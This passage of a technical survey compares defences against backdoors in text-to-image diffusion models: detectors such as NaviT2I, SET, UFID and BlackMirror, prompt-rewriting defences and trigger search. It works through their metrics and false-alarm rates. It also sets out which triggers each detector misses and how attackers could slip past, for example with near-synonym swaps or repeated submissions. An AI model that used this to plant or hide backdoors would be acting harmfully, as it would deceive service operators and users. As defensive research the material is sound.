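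The table also gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. It does not depend on a cutoff, and guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | Threshold on F: F1 | Threshold on F: AUROC | Covariance classifier: F1 | Covariance classifier: AUROC | DAA-S: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
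| Rickrolling | 96.9% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| EvilEdit | 7.8% | 57.1% | 1.7% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| IBA | 0.7% | 94.1% | 0% | 81.5% | 66.7% |
| BadT2I | 22.2% | 59.9% | 0% | 50.3% | 60.5% |

T2IShield fails on EvilEdit and BadT2I because its scores barely separate triggered prompts from clean ones. On IBA, F separates the two groups well (AUROC 94.1%), but the threshold fails because almost none of the triggered prompts fall below 2.5. A cutoff fitted on one attack can therefore be useless against another, even when the score separates the two groups well.

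DAA-S does better on all five attacks, but on IBA and BadT2I its F1 score is no higher than the 66.7% a detector would get on a balanced test by flagging every prompt. Its AUROC on BadT2I is 61.3%, which is not much better than guessing.

DAA needs only the first five or six denoising steps, so a check takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield on the same GPU. The operator can therefore stop a suspicious prompt before the model generates most of the picture. DAA also works better on long prompts. In a test on Rickrolling, both versions of DAA were almost perfect on prompts with more than 60 tokens.

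### Removing one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues explain in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* why earlier detectors fail on BadT2I and EvilEdit. Those detectors assume that the trigger dominates the prompt, so that the other words hardly matter. In a test on four backdoored models, replacing an ordinary word in a triggered prompt barely changed the network's activity under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but did change it under BadT2I and EvilEdit, because those backdoors override only part of the prompt.

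Their detector, NaviT2I, looks for a single token with an unusually large effect. It replaces each token in turn with a padding token, except for common words such as "the", and runs the first denoising step again. For each layer it computes the average absolute change in the outputs, and it adds these up over all layers to get δ(c, c_k), where c is the original prompt and c_k is the prompt without token k. It then divides by how far the text vectors moved:

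V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖

T is the text encoder. Removing an important word changes the meaning, and so the activity, more than removing a minor one, and the division corrects for this. The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the V values below their 75th percentile.

For example, a prompt with six words to test might have the V values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. The 75th percentile is about 1.28, the four values below it average 1.05, and the score is 3.8. If the last value were 1.4 instead of 4.0, the score would be 1.3.

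The method uses only the first step because the prompt has most of its influence early, when the image is still mostly noise. Zhai and colleagues support this with a theorem and an experiment. In the experiment, they switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation, and the finished image followed whichever prompt came first, even when it was used for fewer steps.

NaviT2I needs no triggered prompts to set its cutoff. Zhai and colleagues run it on clean prompts, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and place the cutoff 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, this cutoff wrongly flags 11.5% of clean prompts.

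Over eight variants of five attacks, the AUROC averaged 96.3% and the accuracy 89.3%. The weakest result was on EvilEdit, with an AUROC of 85.5% and an accuracy of 71.7%. BadT2I was also harder to detect when its trigger was a whole sentence than when it was a zero-width space (an AUROC of 89.7% compared with 97.0%), probably because the trigger's effect is spread over several words. The AUROC for VillanDiffusion's trigger "mignneko" was 99.9%, even though the text encoder splits it into two tokens. Zhai and colleagues point out that an attacker usually makes a backdoor depend on all the trigger's tokens together, so removing one is enough to switch it off.

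Longer prompts take longer to screen because each word needs its own pass through the network. Captions in the test set had about six words to remove, so screening one took seven passes and 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield on the same GPU. A prompt that fills all 77 tokens with uncommon words could take as much computation as generating an image.

NaviT2I also runs on models without a U-Net, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer as its denoising network. T2IShield, which needs a U-Net's attention maps, can't run on that model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9% when Rickrolling's trigger replaced the whole prompt and 82.8% when it changed only an attribute.

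### Disturbing the attention on purpose

IBA is a problem for NaviT2I because no single word carries the trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, measured an AUROC of 54.9% for NaviT2I on this attack. Their own detector, SET, disturbs the network instead of the prompt. In a cross-attention layer with scores S and value vectors V, it multiplies the scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

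R(λ) = softmax(λ·S)·V

At λ = 1 the layer works normally. A larger λ concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens, and a smaller λ spreads it more evenly. SET records the mean squared difference between R(λ) and R(1).

Suppose an image region attends to only two tokens, and the first scores 1 higher than the second. The first token gets 73% of the weight. Multiplying the scores by λ = 7 raises its share to 99.9%, and λ = 0.2 lowers it to 55%. If a trigger has taken over the region and the scores differ by 5, the first token starts with 99.3%. Raising λ to 7 changes almost nothing, but lowering it to 0.2 cuts the share to 73%. This may be why factors on both sides of 1 work best. SET uses 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

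The detector collects these differences over the first five denoising steps and several layers into one long vector, and a small neural network g compresses the vector to a point in a low-dimensional space. Training uses 1,000 clean prompts and no triggered ones. It tries to fit the clean prompts into a small sphere around a centre q, by minimising

R² + (1/(νN))·Σ_i max(0, ‖g(f_i) − q‖² − R²)

Here R is the radius of the sphere (not the layer response R(λ)), f_i is the vector for clean prompt i, N is the number of clean prompts, and ν controls how many of them may lie outside. The detector flags a new prompt if its point falls outside the sphere.

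Li and colleagues also prove that, for λ close to 1, the average difference grows as Γ·(λ−1)², where Γ is a constant for each group of prompts. Clean and triggered prompts are separable if their constants differ, but the proof assumes that they do rather than deriving it from how backdoors work. The proof also covers only values of λ near 1, as the paper acknowledges, so only the experiments support using factors such as 20.

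AUROC averaged 95.1% over five attacks, with 92.9% on IBA and 83.4% on EvilEdit. Accuracy was lower, averaging 84.8%. It was only about 65% on each of those two attacks because the sphere fitted to clean prompts put the cutoff in the wrong place for them.

A bigger concern is that the detector's accuracy varied widely with its settings in the ablations. The AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean training prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Using the first three denoising steps instead of five gave 42.0%, and using only the first gave 14.3%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tended to give clean prompts higher suspicion scores than triggered ones. Li and colleagues attribute the effect of sample size to too little coverage below 1,000 prompts and too much variety above it, but such large swings suggest that the training is unstable or that the settings suit these particular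 attacks. A defender with no triggered prompts can't check which settings work on a new model.

SET is also probably slower than DAA and NaviT2I, because one normal run and five scaled runs of five steps each would take about 30 passes through the network.

### Jumps in the predicted noise

The detector in *Backdoor Sentinel* needs only grey-box access. It uses the noise the network predicts at each step, which the service computes anyway. It is meant for an outside auditor who receives these predictions as logs from a company that won't share its model.

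The signal is the difference between the predictions at neighbouring steps:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

Temporal noise consistency (TNC) changes slightly and predictably during generation for clean prompts. For triggered prompts, it jumps at some steps, which the paper attributes to the backdoor pulling the image away from its normal path.

For each step t, the auditor computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this value over 500 clean prompts. The auditor flags a prompt if the prompt's value exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step in the window. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, at steps where the value varies most across clean prompts (mostly early ones), to 6, where it varies least.

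A fixed multiplier k would produce extra false alarms because the detector makes about 30 checks per prompt. With k = 3, a normally distributed value exceeds the limit 0.13% of the time, but over 30 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4%. Neighbouring steps are not independent, so the real figure would differ. Raising k at the later steps reduces these false alarms, and keeping it low at the early steps preserves sensitivity where triggers usually appear.

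Across five attack settings, the average accuracy was 86.1% and the average AUROC was 90.8%. Detection was easy for VillanDiffusion and both forms of BadT2I, but harder for EvilEdit (AUROC 80.4%) and the DreamBooth version of the personalisation attack (81.3%). NaviT2I reached only 65.8% on the DreamBooth attack in the same test. According to the paper, this is because NaviT2I examines only the first step, while this backdoor causes small changes in the early steps and larger ones later. The tests did not include attacks on the text encoder, such as Rickrolling and IBA.

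Detection took 8.3 denoising steps on average. This average is probably for triggered prompts, because the detector can flag those at the first jump, while a clean prompt has to pass every check in the window. Either way, the service already runs those steps to make the picture.

### Which triggers each detector can miss

Each of these detectors relies on an assumption about what a trigger does inside the network, and an attack that violates that assumption can go undetected.

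| Detector | Prompts needed for fitting | Passes through the network per prompt | What the trigger must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Clean and triggered | 50 | Make the other tokens' maps resemble its own |
| DAA | Clean and triggered | 5 or 6 | Slow the change in the end token's attention early on |
| NaviT2I | Clean only | About 7, more for long prompts | Act through particular words, and at the first step |
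| SET | 1,000 clean | About 30 (estimated) | Change how cross-attention responds to scaling |
| Backdoor Sentinel | 500 clean | None beyond normal generation | Cause a jump in the predicted noise |

The next table shows the AUROC of each newer detector, as reported by its own developers. A dash means the main comparison did not include that attack.

| Attack | DAA-S | NaviT2I | SET | Backdoor Sentinel |
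|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.8% | 99.8–99.9% | 99.6% | – |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 98.9–99.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 61.3% | 89.7–97.0% | 99.9% | 95.8–96.7% |
| Personalisation | – | 99.8% | – | 81.3% |
| EvilEdit | 80.2% | 85.5% | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| IBA | 97.5% | – | 92.9% | – |

Good detectors now perform about equally well on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. EvilEdit is hard for all four detectors, with AUROCs between 80% and 86%, probably because its edit makes the network process the triggered prompt much like an ordinary request for the target object.

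These figures come from different tests, and the same detector can score very differently on nominally the same attack. The columns below show who ran each test.

| Detector and attack | Wang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | *Backdoor Sentinel* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield's covariance classifier on BadT2I | 50.3% | 62.1–70.7% | 51.4–57.8% | 99.8% |
| T2IShield's covariance classifier on IBA | 81.5% | – | – | 5.5% |
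| DAA-S on BadT2I | 61.3% | – | – | 97.3% |
| DAA-S on IBA | 97.5% | – | – | 78.3% |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | – | 85.5% | 74.8% | 70.8% |

Some of the gaps probably arise because Wang and colleagues used the version of BadT2I that inserts an object, while Zhai and colleagues used the version that stamps a patch on the picture. The covariance classifier also depends heavily on its training data. An AUROC of 5.5% is odder than one near 50%, because it means the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Only Li and colleagues found BadT2I easy for T2IShield and DAA to detect, which suggests that their backdoored models disturbed the attention more than the other groups' models did. An operator shouldn't rely on a ten-point difference between two detectors unless the same group tested both on the same models.

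### The false-alarm rate a service needs

All of these tests used as many triggered prompts as clean ones, or nearly so. In a real service triggers may be very rare. Let π be the share of prompts that contain a trigger, p the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean prompts that it flags by mistake. The number of false alarms for each real catch is

f·(1−π) / (p·π)

If 1 prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches 90% of triggers and flags 10% of clean prompts will, on average, catch 0.9 triggered prompts and flag about 1,000 clean ones in every 10,000. That is about 1,100 false alarms per catch. NaviT2I's cutoff, which flags 11.5% of clean prompts by design, gives about the same result.

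Setting the number of false alarms per catch to a tolerable value K gives the rate that a service would need:

f = K·p·π / (1−π)

| Share of prompts with a trigger | False alarms per catch when f is 10% | Rate f needed for one false alarm per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 0.00009% |

At 1 in 10,000, the service needs a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, about a thousandth of the rate in the example. Staff time sets a similar limit. A service that receives a million prompts a day and has staff to review 100 can flag at most 0.01% of them.

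Raising the cutoff lowers the false-alarm rate but misses more triggers. To estimate how many, assume that clean and triggered scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. NaviT2I's average AUROC of 96.3% then puts the two means 2.5 standard deviations apart. With the cutoff 1.2 standard deviations above the clean mean, this approximation gives an accuracy of 89.6%, very close to the 89.3% that Zhai and colleagues measured, so it seems fair. A false-alarm rate of 0.009% requires a cutoff 3.75 standard deviations above the clean mean.

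| AUROC | Example from NaviT2I's results | Triggers caught when f is 0.009% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Rickrolling, when the trigger replaces the whole prompt | 73% |
| 96.3% | Average over all attacks | 11% |
| 85.5% | EvilEdit | 1% |

To catch 90% of triggers at a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, a detector would need an AUROC of about 99.98%. Some detectors may come close on the easiest attacks, but none does on EvilEdit. The calculation also depends on the extreme tail of the clean scores, where a normal distribution is least reliable, so operators would have to measure the false-alarm rate directly. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.009% takes about 33,000 clean prompts. Zhai and colleagues used 500 clean prompts per attack, and T2IShield's tests used 3,000 in total.

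A service can partly solve this problem by running a second, slower test on the prompts that the first one flags. In Wang and colleagues' T2IShield, the search for the trigger word also discards false alarms. The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt on their hardware, compared with 14 seconds to generate a picture. If the first test flags 10% of clean prompts, the second adds almost 4 seconds to the average request. If the second test also flags 10% of clean prompts, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 120 false alarms remain for each triggered prompt caught, so the second test needs to be much more accurate than the first.

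When the trigger is a word or character, looking at many flagged prompts together is more promising than judging each one alone. If an unusual word appears in 20 prompts and the detector flags 18 of them, the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁵ at a false-alarm rate of 10%, although each flag alone is very weak evidence. The word could still be a harmless one that always causes false alarms, so the operator would have to test it directly. This approach doesn't work for triggers such as IBA's, which have no word to count, or for a trigger that an attacker uses only once.

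## Screening prompts with access to the images alone

White-box detectors don't work for defenders who can't see the model's weights, such as customers of a hosted image service, companies that build apps on someone else's model, and some firewall operators. These defenders can still look for two signals: images that stay similar when the prompt changes, which *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses, and images that don't match the prompt, which *BlackMirror* uses. They can also skip detection and alter every prompt in the hope of breaking any trigger.

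### How UFID scores a prompt

UFID makes four copies of the prompt, appends a random phrase such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" to each, and generates one picture from the original and one from each copy. On a clean model, the added phrase should change the picture noticeably. A trigger that overrides the whole prompt still produces its target, so the pictures stay alike. If the input is a noise array instead of a prompt, UFID makes the four copies by adding fresh noise with a weight of 0.01.

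A CLIP image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and UFID computes the cosine similarity S for every pair of pictures. The score, which Guan and colleagues call graph density, is

DS = Σ_{m<n} S(y_m, y_n) / (|M|·(|M|−1))

Here y_m and y_n are two of the pictures and |M| is the number of pictures. The sum counts each pair once but the denominator counts it twice, so the score is half the average similarity. UFID flags the prompt if the score exceeds a cutoff τ.

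The invented example below uses a prompt for a dog on a beach, four pictures (six pairs), and a cutoff of 0.42.

| Case | Six pairwise similarities | Average | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.78, 0.74, 0.80, 0.72, 0.77, 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.38 | No |
| Trigger for one fixed picture | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.475 | Yes |
| Trigger that turns the dog into a cat | 0.79, 0.75, 0.80, 0.73, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.385 | No |

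Guan and colleagues set the cutoff by generating one picture from each of 20 clean inputs, computing each picture's average similarity to the other 19, and taking the highest average. The cutoff has to be on the same scale as the score. If the score is half the average similarity and the cutoff is the full average, UFID may never flag anything.

The rule has another weakness when the inputs are prompts. The 20 pictures come from 20 different prompts, but the pictures in a test all share most of one prompt, so they tend to be more alike. Guan and colleagues tested on captions that all described faces or all described Pokémon, where even pictures from different prompts look similar. On a service with varied prompts, the cutoff could be low enough to flag many clean prompts.

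### The theoretical argument

Guan and colleagues justify UFID with a causal argument and a theorem. In the causal argument, a backdoor adds a second route from the input to the target, alongside the ordinary way the input affects the picture in a clean model. A small change to the input leaves the trigger intact, so the second route still works.

The theorem treats the pictures as draws from normal distributions, with variance σ_c for clean inputs and σ_b for triggered ones. According to a lemma, multiplying the variance of the starting noise by ρ² divides the variance of the pictures by ρ². If σ_c is at least σ_b + ρ², then after the perturbation

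σ_c/ρ² − σ_b/ρ² ≥ 1

and two clean pictures are, on average, farther apart than two triggered ones.

The argument assumes most of its conclusion, because its premise is that clean pictures vary more than triggered ones. The lemma also implies that adding noise shrinks the gap between their variances. The proof uses a ρ² of 2, but the method's actual noise weight of 0.01 gives a ρ² of only 1.0001, so the perturbation changes almost nothing.

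The clean pictures probably differ because of the sampler instead. Guan and colleagues tested noise triggers on DDPM models, whose sampler adds new noise at every step, so even the same starting array gives different pictures. DDIM adds no noise during sampling, so two almost identical starting arrays might give almost identical clean pictures, which UFID would then flag. The theorem doesn't cover prompts.

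### UFID's results

The table gives the AUROC that Guan and colleagues report. The second dataset is CIFAR-10 for noise triggers and captioned Pokémon drawings for prompt triggers.

| Attack | Trigger | Faces | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff, single picture | Noise | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, class from the training data | Noise | 96% | 98% |
| TrojDiff, class from other data | Noise | 98% | 100% |
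| BadDiffusion | Noise | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Prompt | 96% | 94% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt replaced | Prompt | 90% | 91% |
| Rickrolling, attribute added | Prompt | 87% | 87% |
| Personalisation | Prompt | 82% | 81% |

UFID detects noise triggers almost as well as TERD, which needs access to the model's weights and made no errors in the same comparison. UFID does worse on prompts. For the personalisation attack on faces, it caught 72% of triggered prompts with 76% precision. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, UFID flagged about 23% of the clean ones.

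The choice of image encoder matters more than Guan and colleagues suggest. On VillanDiffusion's Pokémon model, the four CLIP encoders they tried gave AUROCs from 90% to 97%, but two encoders trained on the ImageNet classes gave 64% and 68%. Encoders trained to classify photographs may be poor at measuring how similar two cartoons are.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested UFID on four existing attacks. It flagged 86.25% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts, 64.25% of Rickrolling's, 40.5% of BadT2I's and 4% of EvilEdit's. It also flagged 15.42% of prompts on an unmodified Stable Diffusion, so it was less likely to flag an EvilEdit trigger than an ordinary prompt on a clean model. Zhang and colleagues had a reason to show detectors failing because they were proposing their own attack, but these four attacks came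 from other groups.

### Why agreement fails when most of the picture still varies

The *BlackMirror* paper includes measurements that help explain these failures. It reports the average similarity among UFID's pictures for clean and triggered prompts.

| Attack | What the trigger does | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Produces a fixed picture | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.128 |
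| Rickrolling | Replaces the whole prompt | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.132 |
| BadT2I | Turns a dog into a cat | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.009 |
| BadT2I | Adds a patch | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.018 |
| BadT2I | Makes the picture black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.016 |
| Rickrolling | Makes the picture black and white | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.007 |

When a trigger makes the model ignore the prompt, the appended phrase has no effect and the images become much more similar. When a trigger only replaces a dog with a cat, the phrase still works, so one image shows a cat with Iron Man and another shows a cat beside a dishwasher. A patch covers a small part of the image, so it barely changes a vector that summarises the whole image. A change of style affects every pixel, but the content still varies from image to image.

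Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID can't separate BadT2I's triggered prompts from clean ones. They propose adding a second term to the score, the negative CLIP similarity between the prompt and the image, which is higher when the two don't match. With this term, they report AUROCs of 94% for swapped objects, 90% for patches and 86% for styles, using 100 prompts for each type.

The measurements in *BlackMirror* are hard to reconcile with this. On BadT2I, the average similarity between prompt and picture was 0.321 for clean prompts, 0.305 when the backdoor turned a dog into a cat, 0.320 when it added a patch and 0.319 when it made the picture black and white. A detector using only this similarity had an F1 of 50% on the patches and 38% on the black-and-white pictures. The two groups may have used different patches and styles, but a defender should test the extra term on patches before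 relying on it.

### How BlackMirror looks for content nobody asked for

BlackMirror compares the prompt and the picture item by item. It uses a language model to read the prompt and inspects the picture with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images.

In the first stage, MirrorMatch, the language model lists the objects named in the prompt. The vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three lists. The language model then matches the two sets, treating synonyms as the same object, and sorts the objects into those in both sets, new objects found only in the picture, and lost objects found only in the prompt.

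New and lost objects are common on clean models too. When the *BlackMirror* researchers flagged every prompt with such a mismatch, the false positive rate averaged 93%. The second stage, MirrorVerify, therefore checks whether the mismatch persists. It randomly removes some of the matched objects from the prompt, which changes the scene but should leave the trigger in place, and generates five new pictures. For each suspicious object o, the vision-language model answers whether picture i contains it, and BlackMirror turns the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

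s_i(o) = exp(yes_i) / (exp(yes_i) + exp(no_i))

For a new object, the stability score is the average of s_i over the five pictures. For a lost object it is the average of 1 − s_i, since a backdoor should keep that object out. BlackMirror flags the prompt if the highest stability score exceeds 0.999.

In the invented example below, the prompt is "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window" with an invisible trigger, and the first picture shows a cat on the bed and a lamp.

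| Object | In the prompt | In the picture | Stability score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, window | Yes | Yes | – | Matched, so BlackMirror may remove them from the new prompts |
| Dog | Yes | No | 0.9996 | Persistently missing |
| Cat | No | Yes | 0.9998 | Persistently present |
| Lamp | No | Yes | 0.41 | Comes and goes |

The cat's score is the highest and exceeds the cutoff, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. Its output also shows the operator what the backdoor seems to do, which a single similarity score can't.

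The cutoff is so strict that a prompt passes if four pictures score 1 and the fifth scores 0.99, for an average of 0.998. On BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, lowering the cutoff to 0.5 raised the false positive rate from 14% to 50%. Raising it to 0.9999 reduced the share of triggered prompts caught from about 90% to 50%. This narrow working range probably depends on how confidently this vision-language model answers, so a defender using another model would have to choose the cutoff again.

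The vision-language model also checks the same pictures for patches and styles, looking for a region that seems pasted in or an artistic style that the prompt doesn't mention. For these two checks, a simple "yes" counts, without the 0.999 cutoff. BlackMirror flags the prompt if any of the three checks finds a persistent deviation.

An object can persist without a backdoor. For example, a clean model may draw grass under almost every cow, whatever else the prompt contains. The grass would count as a new object and might pass both the vote and the verification.

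### BlackMirror compared with UFID

*BlackMirror* compares the two detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Target type | Attack | UFID: F1 | UFID: clean prompts flagged | BlackMirror: F1 | BlackMirror: clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | BadT2I | 66.7% | 52.0% | 87.0% | 14.3% |
| Object | EvilEdit | 60.9% | 37.9% | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| Object | Personalisation | 63.0% | 51.9% | 97.8% | 0% |
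| Object | Rickrolling | 94.6% | 60.0% | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| Fixed picture | VillanDiffusion | 90.9% | 0% | 80.0% | 28.1% |
| Patch | BadT2I | 68.9% | 60.0% | 90.6% | 16.0% |
| Style | Rickrolling | 62.5% | 68.4% | 90.9% | 20.0% |
| Style | BadT2I | 71.0% | 60.0% | 85.7% | 28.0% |

BlackMirror does better than UFID on every type of backdoor except those that produce a fixed picture, where UFID's assumption holds exactly. UFID's two figures for Rickrolling's object attack can't both be right, because a detector that flags 60% of clean prompts can't reach an F1 of 94.6% on a balanced test. UFID's very high false positive rates suggest that its cutoff doesn't suit these prompts. Retuning it might narrow the gap, but wouldn't help much on object swaps, where clean and triggered scores barely differ.

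Averaged over the eight tests, BlackMirror had an F1 of 89.5% and flagged 15.1% of clean prompts, while the white-box detector NaviT2I had an F1 of 87.1% and flagged 9.3%. A detector without access to the weights therefore need not be much less accurate. Asking the vision-language model directly, without BlackMirror's two stages, gave an F1 of 69.3%.

Three details weaken BlackMirror's results. The paper describes 200 prompts for each pair of original and target, but its published rates are consistent with a test of only 50 prompts per attack, in which one false alarm would move the false positive rate by three or four percentage points. The text also reports false positive rates below 5% on object attacks, while the results table lists 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. Finally, a vision-language model labeled which triggered images showed the target, and those where the trigger failed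 were counted as clean. If BlackMirror uses the same model for detection, the labels and the detector would share its errors, and the detector would look better than it is.

BlackMirror had a similar average F1 on a second set of targets, 88.5% compared with 58.7% for UFID. It did worse on a BadT2I backdoor that turned motorbikes into bicycles, catching only 52% of the triggered prompts. Its F1 there was 60.5%, about the same as UFID's 60.0%. The language model may have treated the two vehicles as the same object, since it is instructed to accept close variants. An attacker who swaps one product for a similar one could be just as hard to catch.

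### Altering every prompt so that the trigger breaks

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, don't try to detect triggers. They alter the text of every prompt before it reaches the text encoder, in three steps:

1. A dictionary maps characters from other alphabets to the Latin letters they resemble.
2. The program replaces some words with synonyms or translates them, so that "white cat" may become "white gato".
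3. It randomly deletes, inserts or swaps characters, so that "beautiful car" may become "beautful car".

The method works because a trigger usually depends on its exact wording, not just its meaning. Chew and colleagues plotted the text vectors before and after a Textual Inversion attack. The attack moved "beautiful car" next to the target, a Chow Chow, but not neighbours such as "beautiful automobile". Misspelling a trigger word or replacing it with a synonym therefore restores the ordinary meaning.

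| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two look-alike characters | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.7 | 26.1 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.9 | 31.1 |

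VillanDiffusion's triggers still worked more than a quarter of the time. Its backdoor is in the denoising network, which may respond to text vectors merely close to the trigger's. A customer who knows such a trigger can submit it repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 28% chance of working, there is an 81% chance that at least one of five attempts works. Chew and colleagues didn't test BadT2I or EvilEdit.

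The FID improved in every test when the prompts were altered. Chew and colleagues read this as a sign that the damage to meaning is acceptable, but FID ignores the prompt. They generated the pictures from 3,000 captions describing faces, and a good portrait of the wrong person would not hurt the score. Measuring the harm to the user requires comparing each picture with its original prompt, for example with a CLIP score. Zhang and colleagues write that the method greatly degrades pictures from clean prompts, and Lin and colleagues include it among the defences they test in BackdoorDM.

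Some loss is unavoidable because the defender doesn't know which word is the trigger. Suppose the program changes each word with probability p. A one-word trigger survives with probability 1 − p, so reducing its survival to 1% means altering 99% of the words across all prompts. At p = 0.5, the trigger survives half the time, and a ten-word prompt still has five altered words on average. The changes would do the most damage to names and text meant to appear in the picture, since these have no synonyms.

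The look-alike dictionary offers a much better trade-off because it leaves ordinary English prompts untouched and removes the kind of trigger used in the Rickrolling test. However, it would garble a prompt in Russian or Greek, so a multilingual service could restrict it to words that mix alphabets. Stripping invisible characters would similarly remove BadT2I's zero-width space without affecting the user.

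### How many pictures each method generates

| Method | Pictures per request | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1 | None |
| Altering the prompt | 1 | Rewriting the text |
| UFID | 5 | Comparing 10 pairs of pictures |
| BlackMirror | 6 | Listing the first picture's objects five times, then about 16 yes-or-no questions |

The last figure assumes one question per suspicious object in each of the five new pictures, and uses the average of 3.1 suspicious objects reported in *BlackMirror*.

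On CIFAR-10's small images, Guan and colleagues measured 0.82 seconds per image without UFID and 2.10 seconds with it. They describe the added time on Stable Diffusion as slight, which is possible only if spare GPUs generate the extra images in parallel. Computation still grows about fivefold. In the *BlackMirror* tests, UFID took 24.0 seconds per request and BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds.

The two methods also differ in how long a user must wait. UFID can generate all five pictures at once because its added phrases don't depend on the first picture. BlackMirror needs the first picture to determine which objects to remove, so the user waits for at least two rounds of generation. It could skip the second round when the first picture matches the prompt, but that would rarely help because the first stage found a mismatch for about 93% of clean prompts.

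A service that makes a million pictures a day would need to make five or six million to screen every request. It could instead screen a random 1% of requests after delivering the pictures. With BlackMirror, this would add 5% to the number of pictures. Screening after delivery can't block the first use of a trigger, but a trigger that appears in 100 requests has a 63% chance of being in at least one screened request. At a false positive rate of 15%, the 10,000 daily checks would raise about 1,500 false alarms, so the operator would have to look for words that recur among the flagged prompts.

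## Finding the trigger words in a prompt

When a detector flags a prompt, most of the words in it are harmless. The operator has to identify the trigger words before searching old logs for them or removing the trigger from the weights. Vetting a downloaded model before release is harder, because there is usually no suspicious prompt to examine and the trigger could be anything a user might type.

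### Halving a suspicious prompt

T2IShield, the detector by Wang and colleagues, uses binary search to locate the trigger. It splits the flagged prompt in half, generates an image from the first half, and compares it with the image from the whole prompt. If the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors exceeds 0.85, the search continues inside that half. Otherwise it tries the second half in the same way. If neither half matches, the search drops the prompt as a false alarm. It stops when a single matching token is left.

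In this invented example, the prompt is "a dog on the beach under latte clouds", and the word "latte" makes the model produce the same picture of a cat every time.

| Round | Text | Similarity to the original picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a dog on the | 0.52 | No match |
| 1 | beach under latte clouds | 0.95 | Continue here |
| 2 | beach under | 0.49 | No match |
| 2 | latte clouds | 0.94 | Continue here |
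| 3 | latte | 0.96 | Trigger |

The search needed five extra pictures. With eight tokens, it needs three if the trigger is the first token, six if it is the last, and 4.5 on average. With 64 tokens, it needs at most 12. Skipping the second half's picture whenever the first half doesn't set off the backdoor would save time, but the search could no longer detect false alarms.

Shortening the prompt may also strengthen the trigger. *PEPPER* points out that the attention weights in each image region sum to 1, so if all tokens receive similar attention, cutting a prompt from eight tokens to four raises a one-token trigger's share from about an eighth to a quarter.

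Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts, using eight triggers each from Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion, and report an F1 of 86.4%. CLIP worked better than DINOv2, another image encoder, at all five similarity cutoffs. They write that a higher cutoff raises recall and lowers precision, but their algorithm implies the opposite, because a higher cutoff makes it harder for any half to match. The search then dismisses more prompts, including some with real triggers.

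### When neither half works

The published search fixes the trigger's length at one token. If a trigger needs two adjacent tokens, the search eventually separates them, finds that neither works alone, and reports the prompt as a false alarm. Setting the length to two only partly helps, because an adjacent pair in an eight-token prompt can start at seven positions, and the cuts leave it intact at only four.

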